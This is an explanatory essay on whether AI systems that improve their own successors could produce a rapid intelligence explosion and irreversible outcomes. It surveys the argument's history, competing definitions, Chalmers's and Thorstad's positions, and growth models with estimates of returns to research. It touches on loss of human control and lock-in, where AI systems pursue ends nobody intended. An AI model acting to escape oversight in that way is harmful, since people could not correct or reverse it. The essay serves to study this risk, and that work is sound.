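# Superintelligence through self-improvement: how credible the scenario is and whether its outcomes would be irreversible

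## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

In the scenario of superintelligence through self-improvement, an AI company trains a model that can do the work of the company's own research staff, and runs thousands of copies of it. The copies write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train models. Within months they produce a better model, which does the same work faster, so its successor arrives sooner. After a few rounds, the people in charge are approving changes they have no time to read, and the newest systems outperform human experts at nearly everything. If those systems then pursue ends that nobody intended, or serve only the handful of people who control them, nobody is able to reverse the outcome. The first steps are already routine. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code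 it merged that May. The later steps are conjecture, and well-informed people disagree about them.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, made the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work would design better machines still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good favoured building such a machine, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts an earlier version of the idea from the late 1940s, when John von Neumann supposed that machines below some critical complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could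 build machines more complex than themselves.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. No such system existed by 2023, which is a reason to be cautious about other dated forecasts in this field.

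From 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own code. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes it as the starting point for a system that keeps improving itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and says he plausibly coined it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Present-day versions of the scenario mostly concern a company's whole research operation, in which one generation of models helps to train the next, so the "self" that improves is more like a laboratory than a program.

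In 2026 the scenario entered company policy and the daily news. OpenAI had already described recursive self-improvement in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic's June report went further and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* ranked that report as more important than the company's public dispute with the US government that month. By September, Fortune had run an Associated Press explainer for general readers, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) had also published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*,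 whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

AI companies also have a financial interest in the idea. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and points out that Anthropic was about to list its shares, hoping for a $1.4 trillion valuation. This interest is a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, though it does not make the companies wrong.

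### Four terms with more than one meaning

Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual domain. A program that beats everyone at only one thing, as AlphaGo did at the board game Go, does not qualify. Definitions vary in how much they require. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass any single person, however clever. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. The report starts from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks.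 A system could meet Good's definition and still fall far short of DeepMind's, so two forecasts of "superintelligence" may be about quite different machines.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. Definitions differ on how much of the work people may still do. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Scientific American, covering the same report, loosened this to "with little human input". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "very inclusively", for everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where they do none, and he includes improvements that soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a loose enough definition would cover almost any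 technology in history, since most technologies contribute something to their own improvement. Zhang and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better within a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, in which its capacity to improve also gets better.

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of it has been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. By Anthropic's narrower definition, it has not started. The wider definition is more useful because it focuses on how much of the work humans still do, which can be measured, and avoids disputes over when a threshold was crossed.

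An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven research makes AI capability grow at an increasing rate. Chan and colleagues use the term when advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it in a mathematical sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined it as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. If a company made five years of progress in six months and progress then leveled off, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition would require the final system to be far more capable than humanity as a whole.

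The equations in this setting can reach infinity, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do so. He takes the vertical line on the graph as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point. "Singularity" is the mathematical term for that line, but Genewein and colleagues observe that people also use it for whatever follows a rapid takeoff, with or without the mathematics. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues base their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

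Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and authors describe it by its speed. A takeoff could last decades, though in casual use the word often implies a fast one. It could also happen without a self-improvement loop. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes to superintelligence: more computing power and data for the present kind of model, a new kind of algorithm, and large groups of AI systems that together achieve what no single member could. Several routes could operate at once. Because there are routes other than self-improvement, evidence that the loop is weak does not show that superintelligence will never arrive.

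### What an AI researcher would be improving

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is bad at carrying out tasks. Post-training improves this, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens the patterns that produced the successful attempts.

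Salvaggio explains that much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from a variant of this training in which a program can check the answer automatically, for example by running tests on code. AI research consists largely of code and experiments with measurable results, which is one reason to expect AI systems to become good at it early. This also limits what their success can tell us about other fields. Chan and colleagues point to biology, where feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive, and where the same training method may not work as well.

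All this takes computing power, or "compute", which is the capacity of specialised chips to do arithmetic. A training run for a frontier model can last three months or more. Companies also use a large part of their compute on experiments, in which researchers test ideas at small scale before trying them in a full run, and they need more to run the finished models. Anthropic divides the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). AI has contributed to such work in small ways for a decade. Ord's examples include better algorithms for adjusting a network's weights (2016) and a more efficient method of multiplying matrices (2022).

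Improvements of this sort raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. If a new method matches last year's model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

Genewein and colleagues compare this with the other sources of growth. Each year the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, and they warn that every factor is uncertain. AI researchers could raise algorithmic efficiency without waiting for new factories. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a better model can be used for research almost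 at once, while better chips usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

Higher efficiency strengthens the research workforce because training produces a more capable model from the same chips, and those chips can run more copies of it. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate the number of copies. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model working on an AI research task for up to eight hours, a human working day, produces about 500,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. The calculation assumes that a system of expert quality would need no more computation to run than today's models do, and nobody knows whether that is true. The 20 million would also have to share one company's chips for their experiments,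 which would greatly limit how much they got done.

### Five links, each of which can fail

The scenario holds only if five separate claims are all true.

1. AI systems can do AI research. Writing code is only part of the job, because someone or something has to decide which questions are worth an experiment. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. For Cunningham and colleagues the test is whether AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Passing it would not oblige any company to replace its staff, and regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work.

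2. The gains compound. Each better model has to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines. Cunningham and colleagues answer that it may not, even with research fully automated, if returns diminish fast enough. Progress would then jump and afterwards slow down.

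3. No bottleneck stops them. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the whole process however much the others speed up. Chan and colleagues name computing power, data, tasks that resist automation, and work that simply takes time, such as long training runs. Anthropic has already run into a small one. When Claude began to produce far more code, the people who review code became the constraint.

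4. People cannot respond in time. Threats may move at the speed of software while defences wait on the physical world: a virus copies itself, Chan and colleagues note, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. They also list reasons for hope. AI could speed up safety research, and systems may become superhuman in narrow fields long before they do so in general, which would give society longer to react.

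5. The result is permanent. An irreversible outcome is a state from which people could not return to a comparable range of choices at any realistic cost. Loss of control over AI systems might be one. Lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of particular goals, institutions or rulers, might be another. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, suggests in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that ways to reverse course might exist and that people might decline to use them, because cheap superintelligence would bring benefits that are hard to give up. He adds the sceptics' complaint that anyone who defines superintelligence as able to outwit humanity has put the conclusion into the premises.

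The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each given the ones before it. If every link has a probability of 80%, the chain's probability is about 33%; at 50% per link, it is about 3%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how two people can both find every step plausible and still reach overall probabilities that differ by about a factor of ten. The calculation covers only this route, and a slow takeoff without an intelligence explosion could still end in lock-in.

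The outcome also depends on which link in the chain fails. If AI never acquires the judgement to direct research, the likely result is something like the second of Anthropic's three futures, in which AI development is largely automatic but people still set its direction and judge its results. If the technical links hold and people respond in time, takeoff is very fast but the world's institutions survive it.

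People who discuss the scenario often also claim that it deserves study even if it is improbable, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. This claim needs its own defence. Chan and colleagues come close to it when they write that "the high stakes warrant serious further attention" despite much uncertainty, although they also think that automated research might soon set off an explosion. The claim can hold even if the full chain of events is unlikely, but it requires that the outcome could be permanent, and it assumes that study now would change what people do later. Its weakness is that high enough stakes seem to justify attention to almost anything. Zittrain describes sceptics who raise a version of this objection against those who fear "unknown unknowns", asking how anyone could rebut a problem that by definition nobody can define.

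## The argument that smarter machines would build still smarter ones

Good stated the core of his argument in three sentences. Laid out as numbered steps, with a gap filled in, they come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
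4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, and the improvements would not dwindle along the way.
5. So an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from them. The conclusion depends on step 4, which Good did not support. Ord observes that the repetition is only implicit in Good's passage, and the passage gives no reason to think that the improvements keep their size. Good went straight from step 3 to step 5 with the words "there would then unquestionably be". In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had likewise asserted that an explosion would "clearly" occur.

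Step 3 also proves less than it seems to. Good compared his machine with one person, but designing computers takes large organisations with factories and test equipment. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still be worse at designing computers than a large company.

In his third sentence, Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. Many quotations stop there, but the version on Gizmodo includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

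### Filling in the missing step

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as a series of steps so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He makes each claim "absent defeaters", on the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

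His argument that AI will arrive relies partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have some foresight, so in principle they should be able to produce it faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method used to build the first AI is easy to extend. Copying a human brain in a computer is hard to extend, because even a perfect copy would be only about as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

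The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good's argument. Chalmers supplies its missing premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for as many generations as superintelligence requires. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, gains of 10% per generation reach that level in 49 generations.

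Chalmers then lists three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles would make the thesis false: humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. Even if the thesis is true, a situational defeater such as a war or a resource shortage could stop the process. So could a motivational defeater, if people decided not to build such systems or banned them, or if an AI+ saw no advantage in creating its own replacement.

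He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, though he doubts that a ban would last. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### Gains that shrink

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and illustrates them with gains in intelligence of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The table shows that series and two others, each starting from an intelligence of 1.

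| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%...) | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Half the previous gain (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%...) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the first gain in intelligence is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is better than its predecessor, but none ever gets more than about 21% beyond the starting point. If the 10% is instead divided by the generation number, there is no ceiling, but intelligence takes about 620 generations to double and some six billion to grow tenfold. A defender of the explosion therefore has to show both that each machine can improve on its predecessor and that the gains don't dwindle.

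Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small step above an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether returns stay high over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both replies seem right. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published twenty-six commentaries on Chalmers's paper, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis.

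Speed could make up for some of the loss. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, human-level AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster AIs then take one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule this out, and Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate. Still, a machine only 21% more intelligent than its makers would be formidable if it thought a thousand times faster. Chalmers argues that even a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of an explosion's effects.

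### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

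- If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = cI (where c is a constant) and intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, dI/dt = cI² and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, dI/dt = c and intelligence grows by the same amount every year.

The formula is useful for sorting the considerations. New funding and staff belong in the numerator, and running out of ideas belongs in the denominator. But recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress, so the formula fits every possible history, including one with little progress. Using it to make a forecast requires first finding out how recalcitrance changes.

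Bostrom proposed that the difficulty of adding a unit of intelligence falls as 1/I, where I is the system's current intelligence. He reasoned that if computer systems double in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stays roughly constant, each further unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. On his model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad objects that computing capacity is not intelligence and that the effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling of hardware capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

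The eighteenfold figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad supposes. A doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity about three million times. Recalcitrance, the effort per unit of added capacity, therefore fell more than 100,000-fold even though the effort per doubling rose. If hardware capacity were the same thing as intelligence, Bostrom's explosion would still follow. Thorstad's case depends on his other point, that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware.

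### One machine or many firms

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one system would improve itself in isolation or many firms would improve together by trading with and copying one another.

Yudkowsky expected a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He wrote that year that self-improvement, once past a critical point, would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes this passage as a standard statement of the view. Yudkowsky argued that modest changes in design can have enormous effects, because human brains are built much like those of other apes, yet only humans have a civilisation. He also doubted that AI projects with different designs could make much use of each other's improvements.

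Hanson pointed out that farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory ended up owning it, because people copied, traded and changed employers. Better tools have also always helped people make better tools. He expected machine intelligence to come from many small improvements held by different firms, each of which would do better to buy from the others than to make everything itself. He still thought the world economy might eventually double in a month or less, with the gains spread across it.

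They were arguing mainly about how far ideas leak, which matters more when growth is faster. Suppose one firm is six months ahead of another. The leader's systems would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Leaks and purchases would shorten the six-month lead.

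Both men argued by analogy, and neither had any data on AI systems that improve themselves. The AI company in present-day scenarios doesn't exactly match what either man described. It keeps its best methods secret, as Yudkowsky's project would, but it buys its chips from suppliers and loses staff to competitors.

### Doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption about growth. The assumption he disputes is demanding because it requires exponential or faster growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

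He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that such growth would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Defenders can answer that accelerating growth is less rare than it sounds. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its own size. Both sides are describing the same curve, which accelerated for a very long time and then stopped accelerating, so it partly supports each of them.

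Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it. That is true, but self-improvement also enlarges the workforce. In the economic models that Ord discusses, more efficient AI means more AI labour from the same chips. Whether that labour grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty depends on numbers that the verbal argument does not include.

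The third worry is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't change, the whole process gets only ten times faster. But a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, and researchers who face one slow step have a reason to look for methods that rely less on it.

Much depends on whether improvement has to wait for slow physical processes. Luuk simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses, where greater intelligence improves the choice of what to test but doesn't make the tests faster. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. This favours the argument's defenders as far as AI research consists of quick digital experiments, but not where it requires a training run that lasts three months.

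Physical limits also constrain self-improvement. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, that chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions. Every growth process meets some limit, and nobody in this debate seriously denies it, so the important question is where the limit is. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum possible intelligence. Ord adds that growth could accelerate for a while and then level off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, and a limit that high would still allow superintelligence.

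Thorstad's last objection concerns measurement. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

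The best reply is that whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which equal gains multiply the expected odds of winning by equal factors, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had conceded that his own argument faces a version of this problem, since for any measure of intelligence on which it works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The reply is less convincing for weather forecasts, where progress is measured in extra days of warning rather than on a constructed scale like Elo.

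A blunter objection is that nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025) emphasizes this in *Humanity in the Age of AI* and argues that human researchers devised every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025. But Good's claim was about what would happen after a machine surpassed people at designing machines. If people were still doing the designing, that condition had not been met, so the lack of an explosion is not evidence against the prediction. It does suggest that weaker systems don't cause one by themselves.

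### Intelligence as more than one quantity

The argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing that one system can have more of than another. Many researchers doubt this, even for humans. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's neglect of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument.

Chalmers shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence" or agreement on what it means. The argument requires a self-amplifying ability, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. Programming might be one. It also requires that gains in this ability bring gains in others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

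This fixes the logic but leaves the factual question of whether gains in one ability bring gains in others, which Chalmers calls the problem of correlation. A system might become an outstanding programmer but remain ordinary at diplomacy or medicine. He finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness, and wonders whether wisdom would keep up. He answers that the rapidly growing ability doesn't have to include the others, as long as it includes the ability to build systems that have them. An outstanding programmer with no medical skill might still write an outstanding medical program. That seems likely in fields with good data and quick tests, but much less likely elsewhere.

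Luuk divides the concept further into intelligence, knowledge and control. A system that chooses well among hypotheses may still lack facts that only an experiment can supply, and a system with both the skill and the facts may lack the permission or access to act on them. On this account, an intelligence explosion would not automatically bring a comparable increase in power.

### What follows from the argument

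The argument establishes that an intelligence explosion is possible under stated premises. If machines can design machines that are better designers than themselves, the gains hold up for enough generations and nothing interrupts the process, superintelligence follows. None of the objections shows that these premises contradict each other or the laws of physics.

Good's reasoning does not indicate how long each generation would take. The 49 generations that turn gains of 10% into a hundredfold increase would take about twelve years at three months each, and less than a year at a week each. Chalmers bases his "soon after" on the general pace of computing and the likelihood that the machines will run on faster hardware.

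The argument also doesn't yield a probability. Chalmers thinks there is at least a prima facie case for an explosion, while Thorstad thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't show that it would slow before machines had far surpassed people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two. It judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. The verbal argument can't support a conclusion much stronger than this. Going further requires an estimate of how much improvement a given amount of research produces, and of how quickly those gains shrink.

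## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists already had an equation for research that gets harder as it advances. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth, and most recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, and dA/dt is how fast efficiency rises. The constant δ is each researcher's productivity. Almost everything of interest depends on the two exponents.

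The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. People who work on the same problem at the same time repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, so twice as many researchers usually make progress less than twice as fast. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed at λ = 1 but raises it by only 41% at λ = 0.5.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which Thorstad compared to fishing out a pond. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the staff stays the same size. With β =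 0.5, quadrupling efficiency halves the growth rate.

A human staff of constant size therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that the economy as a whole had sustained it because better technology supported a growing population, which did more research.

### Replacing the researchers with software

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how much computing power the company gives them, C, and on how much work each unit of computing power yields, which is A. So L = CA. Ord puts this into Jones's equation:

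dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, δ C^λ is a constant, k, and the equation simplifies to dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Higher efficiency enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also uses up ideas, which subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, exponential when they are equal, and slower than exponential when β is larger.

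The same condition can be stated in terms of the returns to research, r, which are easier to measure. They are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and in this model r = λ/β. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2.8. More efficient AI means more AI labour, so the workforce grows by more than the next doubling of effort requires, and the loop speeds up. If r is two-thirds, efficiency rises by only 59%, which adds too little labour for the next doubling, and the loop fades.

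In the papers, Ord uses r for the growth exponent p, while Tadepalli and the other economists cited below use it for λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so confusing them never makes a fading loop look like an accelerating one. Their values otherwise differ. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Tadepalli's is 1.5.

A worked example shows how much the exponent matters. In each column the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

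| | p = 1.2 | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for three doublings (8-fold) | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| Months for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| Months for twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | 43 | 120 | 605 |
| Length of the tenth doubling, in months | 1.7 | 6 | 21 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is 13% less time when p is 1.2 and 15% more when p is 0.8. At p = 1.2 the equation reaches infinity after about 46 months, while at p = 0.8 a million-fold gain takes fifty years. But the three cases look similar at first. After three doublings, only five months separate the fastest from the slowest, so a company watching its own progress might not be able to tell which case it was in.

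The loop's speed depends on β as well as r, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). With r = 1.2, ten doublings take about 38 months if β is 0.8 and about 53 months if β is 0.2. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on r, and β affects how sharply it does so.

Two assumptions in this derivation are questionable. The first is that the rate of improvement is a fixed power of A. Ord shows that if dA/dt were A log(A) instead, growth would always be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time. The second is L = CA, which treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they don't become more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on increasing their intelligence.

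### Estimating the returns to research

The usual method needs only two growth rates. If efficiency has risen by a steady percentage each year, then L^λ A^(−β) must have stayed constant, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranged:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

The growth rates are logarithmic, so r is the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. A field whose efficiency doubled three times while its research effort doubled twice has an r of 1.5.

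The best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a stable rate. This finding, often taken as evidence against an intelligence explosion, rules one out if the research workforce stays the same size, but not if the technology itself enlarges the workforce. In the chip industry, the research needed for each doubling of capacity rose eighteenfold over 43 years, a figure Thorstad used against Bostrom. That is about 4.2 doublings of research effort, during which chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so r is roughly 5. The industry still didn't explode, because better chips did not produce more human researchers.

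The estimates for AI software are much closer to 1. Several come from researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. They appear in *Estimating idea production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Parker Whitfill. Two more come from the research organisation Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives one and argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the other. Tadepalli collects these estimates and adds a new one.

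| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several domains | none | 1–4 |

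Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, starting at 1.07, and none lies entirely below 1. Tadepalli reconstructed the chess range because the original study reported only a standard error of 0.15.

The six estimates also overlap in their sources and researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought papers draw heavily on a 2024 study led by Besiroglu, who also co-authored the chess estimate, and Ho worked on three of the six.

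The ranges are wide mainly because nobody outside the companies knows well how fast efficiency or research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that run from 1.5-fold, for small-scale pretraining, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. It's debatable whether to measure research effort by staff at the leading companies, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year, or by the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the slowest efficiency figure by that of the fastest effort figure gives an r of about 0.3, while using the fastest efficiency figure and the slowest effort figure gives about 2.8.

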